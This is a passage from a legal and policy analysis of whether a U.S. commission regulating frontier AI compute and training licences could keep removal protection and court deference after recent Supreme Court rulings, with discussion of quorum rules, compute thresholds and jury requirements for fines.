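The government had not disputed that the governors' protection from removal was constitutional. Justice Thomas raised the point in dissent, and Roberts answered him with the history of two early banks. The federal government owned part of the First Bank of the United States, which the First Congress chartered in 1791, but the bank's directors answered only to private stockholders. Hamilton had insisted that private directors run the bank because he feared that even a suspicion of political manipulation would ruin its credit.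 At the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, the President appointed and could remove only five of the 25 directors. President Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832, and a series of financial panics, ending with that of 1907, eventually persuaded Congress to create the Federal Reserve in 1913. Roberts concluded that the founding generation had deliberately kept monetary policy, the control of money and credit, out of the President's hands, and that the Federal Reserve continues that arrangement.

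Thomas replied that the early banks had no governmental power. They did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or lend to them in a crisis, and Hamilton compared the First Bank's rules to those of a private business partnership. The designers of the Federal Reserve looked instead to European central banks, above all the German Reichsbank. Paul Warburg, one of those designers, later said the 1913 act had brought about "a most radical change".

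Roberts accepted that the Federal Reserve is more powerful than its predecessors, but thought it enough that it follows the principle behind them, because constitutional tradition need not stay "trapped in amber". He could bridge the gap Thomas pointed out only by describing the tradition in general terms. Supporters of an AI commission could try the same.

### Could an AI commission claim the same exception?

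Their best argument would have four premises:

1. Congress may protect officials from removal when political interference in their work, or even the suspicion of it, would do grave and lasting harm.
2. A modern agency can qualify by following the principle behind a founding-era institution, even if it has much greater powers.
3. Compute oversight is vulnerable to this kind of harm.
4. The founding generation kept some comparable work out of the President's control.

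The second premise is the strongest, since Roberts used it himself. The third is also plausible. A President can take credit for a popular new AI system immediately, while the damage from an unsafe one may appear only after he has left office. The government would also have a conflict of interest in licensing AI systems that it buys for its army and offices. Hamilton saw a similar problem in banking, where he thought a government that needed money could not be trusted to run the bank that supplied it.

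The comparison has limits. Interest rates affect the whole economy, whereas a training licence goes to one named company, so issuing one is closer to the FTC's work. Decisions about advanced chips can also affect defence and foreign policy. Even Sotomayor accepted that the Court could step in if removal protection kept the President from carrying out his constitutional duties in areas like those.

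*Cook* does not go as far as the first premise requires. Roberts cited the danger of political manipulation to explain why the founders had protected central banking, but he based his conclusion on the fact that they had protected it. Kavanaugh wrote in his concurrence that the distinct historical tradition mattered most "for constitutional purposes". If the danger of manipulation were enough, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would have an obvious claim to protection, but nobody in the *Slaughter* majority suggested that it had one. Roberts described the possible exceptions in that case as "functions traditionally handled outside the Executive Branch". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) infers from the two rulings that the Court might look for founding-era counterparts when it considers other agencies.

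The argument therefore depends on the fourth premise, and the available examples are three small bodies from the 1790s, which the Justices discussed in *Slaughter*. The Revolutionary War Debt Commission had three members, who settled accounts between the federal government and the states. Their decisions were final, and the 1790 act said they would continue in office until July 1792. Sotomayor applied Manners and Menand's argument about fixed terms to the commissioners and noted that Hamilton later called them independent. Roberts answered that the act set no limit on removal and that Hamilton meant independent of the Treasury, not of the President.

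The other two are the Sinking Fund Commission and the Mint Board of 1792. Most members of both were cabinet secretaries, whom the President could fire, but the Chief Justice also sat on each. The dispute over whether the President could have removed him from the Sinking Fund Commission also applies to the Mint Board. No President is known to have done so, which leaves the law uncertain but does not establish a tradition of protection.

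The Mint Board is the most relevant of the three to compute oversight because it supervised yearly tests of the gold and silver in the Mint's coins. It is a distant precedent for a body that tests AI models against a public standard, but it tested the government's own product. None of the three bodies told a private company what it could build, so even if Roberts was wrong about removal, they would be weak precedents for a licensing commission.

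Roberts gave no general answer to Sotomayor's question of why only monetary policy should be exempt. He upheld the Federal Reserve's protection from removal even though it already has enforcement powers, including the power to seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, the same daily maximum as in the Romney-Reed AI bill. So an agency can hold executive power and keep its protection if its central function is exempt. But Roberts said in a footnote that he was not suggesting Congress could give the Federal Reserve further regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy", so Congress cannot count on protecting compute oversight by assigning it there.

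The Federal Reserve's unusual structure also sets it apart. When the Supreme Court suspended the reinstatement of two fired officials in May 2025, it distinguished the Fed as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity", according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025). Commercial banks own the Fed's twelve regional banks, whose representatives help set policy, and the Fed controls its own budget. An AI commission could copy the budget rule fairly easily. Copying the rest would mean letting chip owners and developers own part of their regulator, and the commission would still lack the Fed's precedent of a founding-era bank.

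The exception itself is also insecure. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, dissented in *Cook* because she thought the constitutional question was outside the case. The Congressional Research Service reports that she saw "serious tension" between the two rulings and thought the history of the banks needed much more than a few paragraphs. She did not say that the governors' protection was invalid. Justices Alito and Gorsuch also objected that the Court had decided too much at an early stage, and only Justice Thomas argued that the protection is unconstitutional.

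An AI commission would need five votes to keep its protection from removal. The three *Slaughter* dissenters would probably provide three. The other two would most likely have to come from Roberts and Kavanaugh, the only Justices who joined both majorities, but both tied the exception to central banking. The government had also conceded the point in *Cook*, and it would probably contest protection for an AI commission. A general AI exception is therefore unlikely, which leaves two narrower possibilities.

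### A body that only measures and reports

Congress could give the last two jobs in the table to a separate, protected body that tests models, studies computing capacity and reports its findings. Roberts wrote that not every office created by Congress carries executive power. His examples included the Boy Scouts of America and Georgetown University, which both have congressional charters. It is hard to infer from them whether a federal body with access to a developer's unreleased model would also lack executive power.

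A limited chip registry might also fit. The statute itself would have to specify who must file and what they must disclose, and the body would receive the filings and publish totals. This resembles the collection of campaign-finance reports that *Buckley* let the election commission continue. However, the registry would depend on honest filings, because the body could not fine a company for omitting chips.

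Access to models is less certain. Congressional committees can subpoena documents, so a body that assists Congress could perhaps demand a developer's training logs. If the developer refused, someone would have to decide whether to sue, and *Buckley* classed that decision as executive. In practice, the decision would fall to the Attorney General, whom the President can fire. The body could instead rely on voluntary access, but the developers with the worst results would have the most reason to decline.

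Judges may also read the category narrowly. Judge Friedrich's ruling on the National Transportation Safety Board is one sign of this, although it did not rest on accident investigations alone. Sotomayor expected the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters and cannot fine anyone, to lose its independence. A statute would have a better chance of being upheld if it required the body to send its reports mainly to Congress, because the passage Roberts quoted from *Buckley* concerns powers that help Congress legislate.

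The drafters' hardest choice would be how much legal effect to give a test result. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), Congress had assigned the Comptroller General, who heads its audit office, to calculate spending cuts that the President then had to order. The Supreme Court held that this was execution of the law, even though the Comptroller General's role was to report figures. By the same reasoning, a body whose finding automatically blocked a model's release would be executing the law. To keep its role informative, the body would have to leave the decision to an official who could ignore the finding.

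The loss would therefore be large. Suppose the body discovered that a developer was carrying out an unreported training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or that a new model could help users attack a power grid. It could publish the finding and warn Congress, but it could not stop the run, delay the release or fine the company. A Secretary of Commerce who wanted the model on the market could decline to act.

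Removal protection would still be useful here, because the President could not replace the testers to get a better result or hide a bad one. Its usefulness depends on whether Congress, customers or the public act on the results, and on where Congress houses the body. Placing it in the legislative branch would have both advantages and problems.

### A separate tribunal for licence disputes

Roberts also declined to rule on "non-Article III courts", which Congress creates outside the Constitution's article on the judiciary, so their judges do not have life tenure. His examples were the Tax Court, which hears disputes over federal tax bills, and the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. He noted that the government itself had said at argument that these courts raise a "different set of questions".

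Congress could use this opening by leaving licensing to commissioners whom the President can remove at will and creating a small court to hear appeals. A developer that was refused a licence or lost one could ask the court to overturn the decision. The judges would have fixed terms and protection from removal, and would only decide cases.

Roberts's discussion of *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), a case about a justice of the peace in the District of Columbia, gives this design some support. He wrote that Congress may stop the President from firing the District's judges because they exercise the District's judicial power, not the President's power. A defender of the licence court could argue that its judges would likewise decide disputes between the government and a company, not carry out the President's policy. The nearest precedent is *Wiener*, which involved a commission that only judged claims,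 but Sotomayor doubted that such bodies could safely rely on that case after *Slaughter*.

The opposing argument comes from *Slaughter* itself. Roberts treated the FTC's in-house judging as executive, and Sotomayor pointed to an earlier opinion saying that executive agencies must be using executive power when they decide cases. She could not see what would separate the Tax Court from other agencies that judge disputes. The D.C. Circuit's December 2025 ruling also suggests that judging disputes may not shield an agency's members from removal, because it covered the Merit Systems Protection Board, which mainly hears appeals.

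The licence court would therefore need to resemble the Tax Court as closely as possible. It should be separate from the commission, as the Tax Court is from the IRS, and have no power to write rules, open investigations or bring cases. Placing the judges inside the commission would be riskier because, as the Congressional Research Service notes, *Slaughter* may also affect administrative law judges, who hear cases within agencies.

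Even if the courts accepted the design, the tribunal would have little control over policy, because removable commissioners would write the licensing standards and the judges would only apply them. Congress could also send appeals to the ordinary federal courts, where life tenure secures the judges' independence. Gorsuch's concurrence in *Slaughter* suggests that he would prefer this, since he wants independent judges and juries to decide disputes over private rights. The argument for a special tribunal would be that it has more expertise and can rule faster, which matters to a developer whose chips stand idle during an appeal.

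A licence court would also protect companies better than it protected the public. If a President pressed the commission to refuse a licence to a company that had criticised him, the company could appeal to judges he could not fire. But if he pressed the commission to approve an unsafe training run by a company he favoured, that company would have no reason to appeal. Congress would have to give someone else, such as a state attorney general, the right to challenge an approval, and the challenger would need to learn of the approval before the run finished.

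## What does the end of Chevron deference change for an AI commission?

For forty years, under a rule called Chevron deference, courts often accepted an agency's reading of unclear language in its own statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). An AI commission created now would have to expect judges to decide for themselves what unclear language in its statute means.

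### From *Chevron* to *Loper Bright*

The rule takes its name from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let states count a whole group of machines as one source, as though they stood under a single bubble. The Supreme Court upheld the policy and gave judges two steps to follow:

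1. Ask whether Congress directly addressed the precise question. If it did, follow Congress.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, accept the agency's reading as long as it is permissible, even if another reading seems better.

It did not matter whether the agency had changed its mind, so a new administration could swap one permissible reading for another.

*Loper Bright* was a dispute over who pays for observers on Atlantic herring boats. A federal statute let the National Marine Fisheries Service require fishing boats to carry observers. Congress had made owners pay for them in some fisheries but had not addressed Atlantic herring. The agency decided that herring boat owners should pay too, up to $710 a day, which it estimated could cut an owner's annual returns by as much as 20 per cent. The D.C. Circuit found the statute unclear and deferred to the agency's reading.

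Chief Justice Roberts rejected Chevron deference. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how agencies act and how courts review them, directs judges to "decide all relevant questions of law". Roberts reasoned that statutes are often ambiguous by accident or because Congress never considered the question, so judges should not treat ambiguity as a decision to let the agency choose. In his view, even an unclear statute has a best reading, and any other reading "is not permissible."

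An agency's interpretation of a statute can still persuade a judge. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), its weight depends on how thorough and well reasoned it is and on whether the agency has been consistent. Roberts added that an interpretation may be especially informative where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

He also accepted that the best reading of a statute is sometimes that Congress gave the agency a choice. Congress can expressly authorise an agency to define a term, tell it to "fill up the details" of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then decides the limits of the agency's discretion and whether the agency gave a reasoned explanation for what it did within them.

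*Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright* (Hickman and Wildermuth, 2025) says this more restrained review arguably echoes Chevron. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), from the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group that welcomed the ruling, denies that Chevron has been revived, because a judge must first identify the delegation and determine its limits without deferring to anyone. This disagreement would have little practical effect on a commission with a carefully written statute, but it would immediately affect one whose statute is vague.

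### Law, fact and policy

*Loper Bright* changed only how courts handle questions of law. Judges still defer to agencies on facts and policy. Courts set aside a policy choice if it is "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion", and a factual finding from a formal proceeding if "substantial evidence" does not support it.

In compute oversight, whether "training" includes fine-tuning a finished model would be a question of law. How many operations a company used in a training run would be a question of fact. If Congress let the commission decide how often developers must report, requiring monthly or quarterly reports would be a policy choice.

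Some disputes mix these categories. In *Gray v. Powell* (1941), the Supreme Court deferred to an agency's finding that a railway with arrangements at several coal mines was not a coal "producer". It did so because Congress had specifically left that decision to the agency. Roberts kept the precedent but limited it to decisions closely tied to facts. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation concedes that it is now unclear how much courts should defer to agencies on such mixed questions.

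### One threshold, written two ways

Suppose Congress wants developers to report large training runs. Version A of the statute requires reports on any model trained with "significant" compute and gives the commission a general power to write rules. Version B requires the commission to set a threshold by rule between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ operations, consider specified dangers, and revise the number every year. Under either version, the commission sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and a developer that used 2 × 10²⁶ sues.

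| Question | Version A: "significant" compute | Version B: a number within a range |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the last word on the number? | Judges, unless they find that "significant" leaves the commission a choice | The commission, if it explains itself |
| Who decides what counts as an operation? | Judges | Judges, unless Congress also delegates that definition |
| Who measures the developer's run? | The commission, with deferential review | The commission, with deferential review |
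| Who decides whether 10²⁴ would be lawful? | Judges, by reading "significant" | Congress has already ruled it out |

Under *Chevron*, the commission would probably have won with Version A, since "significant" is ambiguous and 10²⁶ is a permissible reading. Now a judge would consult dictionaries, the rest of the statute and the commission's reasoning, and might conclude that Congress meant only the few largest training runs in the world. The commission's best reply would be that "significant" is a flexible word like "appropriate", so Congress intended to give the commission a choice.

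That reply is risky. Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* reports one practitioner's view that a general power to write rules does not entitle an agency to deference unless Congress also grants it some discretion. The Supreme Court may narrow this route to deference further. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, Justice Gorsuch questioned whether courts should still recognise implied delegations during an October 2026 argument about sentencing guidelines, although most Justices seemed reluctant to upset the precedent in that case.

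To win under Version B, the developer would have to show that the commission chose a number outside the range, skipped a required procedure, ignored important evidence or failed to explain its choice. Persuading a judge that 3 × 10²⁶ would be a better number would not be enough.

Suppose developers learn to get the same capabilities from a tenth of the compute. Under Version B, the commission can lower the threshold to 10²⁵ at the next yearly revision. After a second tenfold improvement, it would need a threshold of 10²⁴, which is below the range, so only Congress could make the change. Each revision would also be a new rule that developers could challenge in court, and the lawsuit could easily still be going when the next revision is due.

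A change in how developers use computing would be harder to handle than a gain in efficiency. If they moved most of their computing from training to answering users' questions, the size of the training run would no longer be a good guide to what a model can do, and setting the threshold anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ would not fix that. Congress could prepare by letting the commission add another trigger, such as results on specified tests, but it would then be delegating a larger decision.

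The vaguer wording of Version A might let the commission change its threshold over time, if a judge agreed that "significant" means significant by the standards of the day. But Roberts wrote that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, so a developer could argue that the word refers to the scale of computing Congress had in mind. If the commission had defended 10²⁶ for three years and then switched to 10²⁵, a court would have less reason to respect its reading under *Skidmore*. Before 2024 an agency could sometimes replace even a court's earlier reading of a statute with its own. It can no longer do so, and a commission that lost its first case might have to use the judge's number until Congress acted.

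The bills in Congress mostly avoid the problem in Version A. The two Senate bills with a threshold state the number outright, and the House version of Sanders's bill, with its yearly adjustments, is close to Version B.

### How agencies have fared in court

*Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, is the usual baseline. It covers 1,558 agency interpretations in federal appeals court decisions from 2003 to 2013 that cited *Chevron*. The courts upheld 71 per cent of these interpretations, and the rate was nearly 25 percentage points higher when judges applied the doctrine than when they did not.

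In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours strong regulation, examined 91 rulings from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Judges accepted the agency's interpretation in 52 of them, or 57 per cent. The group compares this with a success rate of about 77 per cent under *Chevron*, but that figure covers only the cases in which judges applied the doctrine. The 71 per cent figure is the fairer comparison, though still a rough one because the two studies chose their cases differently.

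The centre's breakdown is more useful to someone drafting an AI statute. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the judge found that Congress had delegated discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which the judge thought the text was clear. They won 27 of 49 others, in which judges looked for the best reading without finding any delegation, and citing *Skidmore* made almost no difference.

These figures favour Version B, but they exaggerate how much good drafting can achieve. A judge inclined to uphold a rule has a reason to find that Congress delegated discretion, so the finding may partly result from the judge's sympathy for the agency. Eighteen cases is also a small sample.

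An AI commission's rules may be especially vulnerable in court because they would all be new, with no long-standing practice behind them to persuade a judge. Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, found that in the first six months after the decision, lower federal courts invalidated new rules almost 84 per cent of the time, far more often than they rejected other agency actions. Six months is a short period, and later cases may look different.

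*Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero 2026) reports a Justice Department attorney's more optimistic view that appeals courts have mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The department has an interest in saying so because it defends agencies in court, but the claim is consistent with a success rate of 57 per cent.

Historical evidence also suggests that deference rules matter less than lawyers assume. *Deference Realities* (2026) used language models trained with the help of legal experts to classify about 500,000 published cases, and measured how often agencies won from 1875 to 2020. Agencies did not consistently win more often after courts formally became more deferential, including after *Chevron* in 1984. One possible reason is that busy judges lack the time to reconsider most agency decisions from scratch, and can reach the result they want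 under any doctrine in the few cases they care about.

The data stop four years before *Loper Bright*, and win rates can hide deference's effect. If deference encourages agencies to try bolder readings of statutes, they may win just as often as they would without it, but with bolder readings upheld. Now that deference has ended, a cautious AI commission could win most of its cases because it never attempts the rules it most needs.

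### How much power can Congress hand over?

Even clear statutory wording may not be enough when an agency claims a very large power. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency claiming "extraordinary" regulatory authority must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power-station emissions.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers statute did not let the President impose tariffs. Roberts relied on the major questions doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Barrett joined him on that point. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. Those tariffs were President Trump's own policy, so a commission could not count on a President's order to exempt its rule from the doctrine.

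The threshold in Version B would probably survive this test, because Congress would have expressly authorised it. The commission would be at greater risk if it stretched a modest power into a bigger one. Suppose Congress gave it only reporting duties and a general instruction to protect the public, and after an accident it ordered every training run above 10²⁶ operations to stop. Developers would have a good case that this was an extraordinary power over a major industry. If Congress wants the commission to license or halt training, it should say so explicitly.

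The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from giving away its power to make laws. In practice, courts have asked only whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court last struck down statutes on this ground in 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), six Justices kept that lenient test. They upheld the charges that telecommunications companies pay to fund subsidised phone and internet service, and refused to require a numerical cap.

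A commission that must choose a compute threshold between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ for stated reasons would therefore have more guidance from Congress than the Constitution currently requires. A law that told it only to regulate "significant" compute would probably be constitutional too. A power to refuse to license any training run that is "not in the public interest" is more doubtful. Courts have long accepted a similarly broad standard for broadcasting licences, but Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito, who dissented in 2025, would limit such delegations more strictly.

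### Fines now need a jury

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud through its in-house judges. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of lawsuits that common-law courts traditionally heard. The Justices put most weight on the fact that the penalties were meant to punish.

The ruling seemed to threaten dozens of agencies' power to impose fines, but in June 2026 *FCC v. AT&T* showed how Congress can preserve it. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined four phone companies over their handling of customers' location data, including about $57 million for AT&T. The Court upheld the procedure 8–1 because the fines were not binding. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that a company could refuse to pay without further penalty or interest. The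 Justice Department would then have to sue and prove the whole case to a jury, which would not have to defer to the FCC's findings.

An AI commission could copy this procedure. It could find that a developer had hidden a training run, announce a fine of $100 million and publish its reasons. But if the company didn't pay, the Attorney General would decide whether to pursue the money. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could instead let the agency send its own lawyers to court. That would remove one political appointee from the process, though the President could still dismiss the commissioners who direct those lawyers.

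Some sanctions do not need a jury. An order refusing a training licence takes no money from the company, so *Jarkesy* probably does not apply to it, and judges have traditionally issued injunctions without juries. A commission could therefore ask a judge to stop an unlicensed run quickly and seek a fine later. The Court also recognises an exception for certain "public rights", including some matters of foreign commerce. Penalties for illegal chip exports might fall under it, but the Justices have never fully defined the exception, and they warned in *Jarkesy* against applying it too broadly.

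### Gorsuch's warning

In his concurrence in the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* ruling, Gorsuch agreed with the majority. He then asked what would happen to the legislative and judicial powers Congress had given independent agencies, and whether Congress would have delegated so much power had it known the President would control it.

Gorsuch thought Congress would "very possibly not" have given agencies such broad powers if Presidents could fire their heads at will. He cited evidence that in the debates before 1914 nobody proposed a trade commission that was not independent. James Landis, who championed such agencies in the 1930s, had observed that giving broad powers to removable officials risked "merely increasing" the President's power. Gorsuch admitted that the evidence is mixed, since Congress also gave sweeping powers to departments whose heads Presidents could always fire. The AI bills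 that would give strong powers to removable officials are further evidence against his view.

He also worried about how the powers combine. A company that has angered the White House might survive one agency's investigation, but perhaps not if a second agency also issued a hostile rule and prosecutors brought a case under the rules of a third. A frontier AI commission would add the power to withhold permission for a company's main product. Many AI developers also sell to the government and need its approval for mergers and exports, so they would find it hard to resist.

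Congress would find it hard to take back power it had delegated to the commission. It can delegate authority by simple majorities if the President signs the bill. But a President who wants to keep that authority can veto its repeal, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each chamber to override the veto (67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes). Justice Gorsuch called this a ratchet. The Congressional Research Service lists reclaiming an agency's powers or dividing them among other agencies as options for Congress, but the President could veto those too. Congress still controls the commission's funding, although cutting it would limit useful oversight along with abuses.

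An expiry date, like the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill, would make a regulatory power lapse unless Congress renewed it, and a President could not preserve it with a veto. But opponents of regulation could then block the renewal even if the programme were working well.

Gorsuch wanted the solution to come mainly from judges, who would enforce the nondelegation and major questions doctrines more strictly, reject vague prohibitions and send more disputes to juries. No other justice joined his opinion. If a majority later adopted his approach, an AI commission might still be able to choose a number within a range, since he accepts that Congress may leave details to others. A power to decide which AI systems are "safe" would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge.

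### Can judges do the work of independent commissioners?

Whether courts defer to an agency's reading of a statute is a separate question from whether the President can remove its leaders. Courts applied *Chevron* to the EPA, whose head the President could always dismiss, and the agency that lost in *Loper Bright* was part of the Department of Commerce. In 2023 Congress could have given an agency both deference and removal protection, but today an AI commission with executive power would most likely have neither.

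*Chevron* rested partly on the idea that agencies answer to the public through the President. That reasoning never fitted independent commissions well. *Slaughter* would have made it fit, but by then the Supreme Court had stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of statutes.

Stricter review gives a politically directed commission less room to reinterpret its statute. Suppose an appeals court has held that "significant" compute begins at 10²⁶ operations, and a new President wants the threshold raised to 10²⁷ to please a favoured developer. Under *Chevron*, his commissioners might have adopted a new reading. Now they would have to persuade the courts to change their interpretation or ask Congress to amend the statute.

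This protection may matter less than it seems. Justice Gorsuch complained that agencies under *Chevron* changed their interpretations with each election. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* describes research by Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack, who found that agencies rarely reversed an interpretation once a court had upheld it. But future commissioners may reverse interpretations more often than the agencies studied, because the President can now fire commissioners who resist.

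The same President would have an easier time under Version B. Congress has let the commission choose the threshold, so the commission could raise it to 10²⁷ if it gave a reasoned explanation. Courts do enforce this requirement. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected the Reagan administration's repeal of a car-safety rule because the agency had not adequately explained it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court blocked a census question after finding the official reason contrived. But a careful commission can usually produce a plausible explanation, especially in a field where experts disagree about which models are dangerous.

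Judges also can act only when someone with a sufficient stake sues. As with the licence court, a developer has no reason to challenge an approval it wanted, and the people at risk may be unable to show a specific injury. If commissioners stop enforcing a rule, courts presume that they cannot review that decision. An independent commissioner could object from inside the agency, vote against the approval and demand an inspection before anyone was harmed.

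Lawsuits are also slow. The herring companies filed their suit in February 2020, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 2024. Judges can suspend a rule during a case, but that helps a developer resisting a strict rule at least as often as it helps the public.

Judges also differ along party lines. Bloomberg Law's *Growing Judicial Polarization Complicates NLRB’s Court Tests* found that the labour board won 62 per cent of its cases before panels of only Republican appointees, nearly 30 per cent below its rate before panels of only Democratic appointees. The outcome of an AI case could therefore depend on which judges heard it, even though life tenure protects them from the President.

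Judicial review therefore partly substitutes for independence when a commission exceeds its powers, but it does little more than slow formal rule changes when a commission underuses them. Congress can make review more effective by narrowing the range in Version B. If the ceiling were 2 × 10²⁶ instead of 10²⁷, no President could use the commission to exempt larger runs, and a court could enforce that limit without judging anyone's motives, but the narrower range would go out of date sooner.

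## Which safeguards survive when commissioners can be fired at will?

After *Slaughter*, Congress can still give an AI commission fixed terms, party limits, quorum rules and most other features of an independent agency, but the President could dismiss its commissioners at any time.

Some agencies, such as the SEC and the FCC, stayed independent of the White House for decades although their statutes contain no clause restricting the removal of commissioners. In his concurrence to the Supreme Court's ruling, Gorsuch observed that the SEC and the Federal Election Commission had generally remained independent without such a clause, and that in 2018 the D.C. Circuit assumed SEC commissioners were protected from removal. Convention protected these agencies, and a new AI commission would start without one.

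Kirti Datla and Richard Revesz, in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)* (2013), compared seven features that lawyers associate with independence. They found no feature that every supposedly independent agency shared, and concluded that agencies lie on a spectrum. Jennifer Selin measured the legal structure of more than 300 federal bodies in *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015). She separated limits on who can lead an agency from limits on politicians' power to review its policies, and an agency can have many limits of one kind and few of the other. Both studies suggest that independence never depended on removal protection alone. But they describe a period when many agencies had that protection alongside the other features, so they can't show how well a quorum rule or a separate budget works without it.

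### Terms, confirmation and party limits

A fixed term is still lawful if the President can end it early, as in Madison's plan for the Comptroller of the Treasury. Madison argued that the Comptroller would also depend on the Senate, which would have to approve him again for each new term. The President could fire an AI commissioner before her five-year term ended, but the term would still expire on a known date, and she would need the Senate's consent to serve another.

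Many statutes let members stay after their terms expire until a successor takes office. This keeps a commission running, but it also lets a President avoid a Senate vote and keep a loyal member in place by nominating no one. Congress could cap the extra time at, say, a year, though this would leave more seats empty.

Senate confirmation gives Presidents a reason not to fire commissioners, because each replacement needs a Senate vote. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate can influence whom a President nominates, and may be able to limit what an agency does by refusing to confirm anyone. This safeguard is stronger for commissions than for single directors. The Federal Vacancies Reform Act lets Presidents fill many vacant posts with acting officials, but it excludes members of multi-member bodies that run independent establishments. Congress would have to place the AI commission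 outside the executive departments to be sure the exclusion applied. In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court also narrowed the President's power to make appointments while the Senate is away.

These safeguards do not help much if the President's party controls the Senate, since a simple majority confirms nominees. They also do not force him to nominate anyone.

Party limits are easier to defeat. Before *Slaughter*, they seem to have had a real effect. Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel estimated commissioners' political views in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018) and found that in recent decades Presidents' appointees from the other party did hold different views. One reason is that the parties have sorted by ideology, so a Republican President can no longer easily find a conservative Democrat. But a party limit does not require the President to fill the minority's seats. By January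 2026 neither the SEC nor the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, had a Democratic member. Trump had fired none of their commissioners, but the Democrats had left and nobody had replaced them.

Minority members can still be useful while they remain in office. Todd Phillips, who has taught law at Georgia State University, describes them in The Bulwark's *The Supreme Court Broke Independent Agencies* as a built-in monitoring system that alerts the public when the majority goes too far. A commissioner might publish a dissent even if she expects to be fired for it.

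### A President fires both minority members

Suppose an AI commission has five seats, with a limit of three per party, and the President's party holds three. A developer applies for a licence for a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The application fails by three votes to two because both minority members and one member of the President's party think the company's safety tests are inadequate. The President wants the run to go ahead and fires the two minority members.

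If the statute has no quorum rule, courts apply the common-law rule that a majority of the seats makes a quorum and a majority of that quorum can act. In *FTC v. Flotill Products* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld an FTC finding supported by only two of the three participating commissioners. The AI licence would therefore pass by two votes to one, without any new appointments. Senator Bennet's bill, with its quorum of three, would produce the same result.

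If Congress leaves out a quorum rule, a commission can write one that shrinks as members leave. The FTC's own rules define a quorum as a majority of the members who are in office and not recused. Justice Sotomayor warned that enough firings could reduce a commission to its chair. The CFTC reached that point through departures alone. When Michael Selig became its chair in December 2025, he was the only member of the five-seat commission. The CFTC's statute is worse than one with no quorum rule, because it says that vacancies do not impair the powers of the remaining members.

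With a quorum of four, the three remaining members could neither grant nor refuse the licence until the President filled a fourth seat. His party already holds the three seats it is allowed, so he would have to nominate someone from outside it, and the Senate would have to confirm the nominee. He could choose an independent who shares his views. Once she took her seat, the licence would pass by three votes to one, some months later than it would have without the quorum rule.

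A four-vote rule for granting licences is stronger because the outsider must agree as well as attend. The three remaining members could not approve the run, even unanimously. But they could do everything else by simple majority, including raising the licensing threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, after which the run would need no licence. To prevent this, Congress would have to apply the four-vote rule to exemptions and higher thresholds too.

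| Rule in the statute | What the three remaining members can do | If training needs a licence | If training may proceed unless the commission objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quorum rule | Everything, by two votes to one | The licence passes | The run goes ahead unless two members object |
| Quorum of four | Nothing, until a fourth member arrives | The application waits | The run goes ahead, because nobody can object |
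| Four votes to grant a licence | Everything except grant licences | The licence fails, unless they raise the threshold | The rule has no effect |

Phillips and Nicholas Bednar, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, have proposed a quorum rule that requires both Democratic and Republican members to be in office and not recused. A friendly independent would not satisfy it. The minority might still lose every vote, but it would be represented. Phillips argues that the proposal is constitutional because it protects nobody's job. The President can fire any member, but if that breaks the quorum, the agency cannot act until the Senate confirms a replacement.

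He is probably right about ordinary quorum rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court has never questioned "generally applicable" procedures that Congress sets for agencies, and the National Transportation Safety Board already has a statutory quorum. A quorum rule tied to party membership is less clearly safe. The government could argue that it forces the President either to work with opponents or to lose an agency he uses to carry out the law, and Roberts wrote that Congress may not "saddle" the President with people he cannot work with. But the President could still fire any individual opponent, and *Slaughter* left the FTC's existing party limit in place.

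Presidents have also been willing to leave an agency unable to act. When Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, he left the National Labor Relations Board with two members, one short of its quorum. It could not decide cases until the Senate confirmed new members that December. The Federal Election Commission, which needs four of its six members to act, fell below that number in the spring of 2025, after Trump fired one commissioner and others left.

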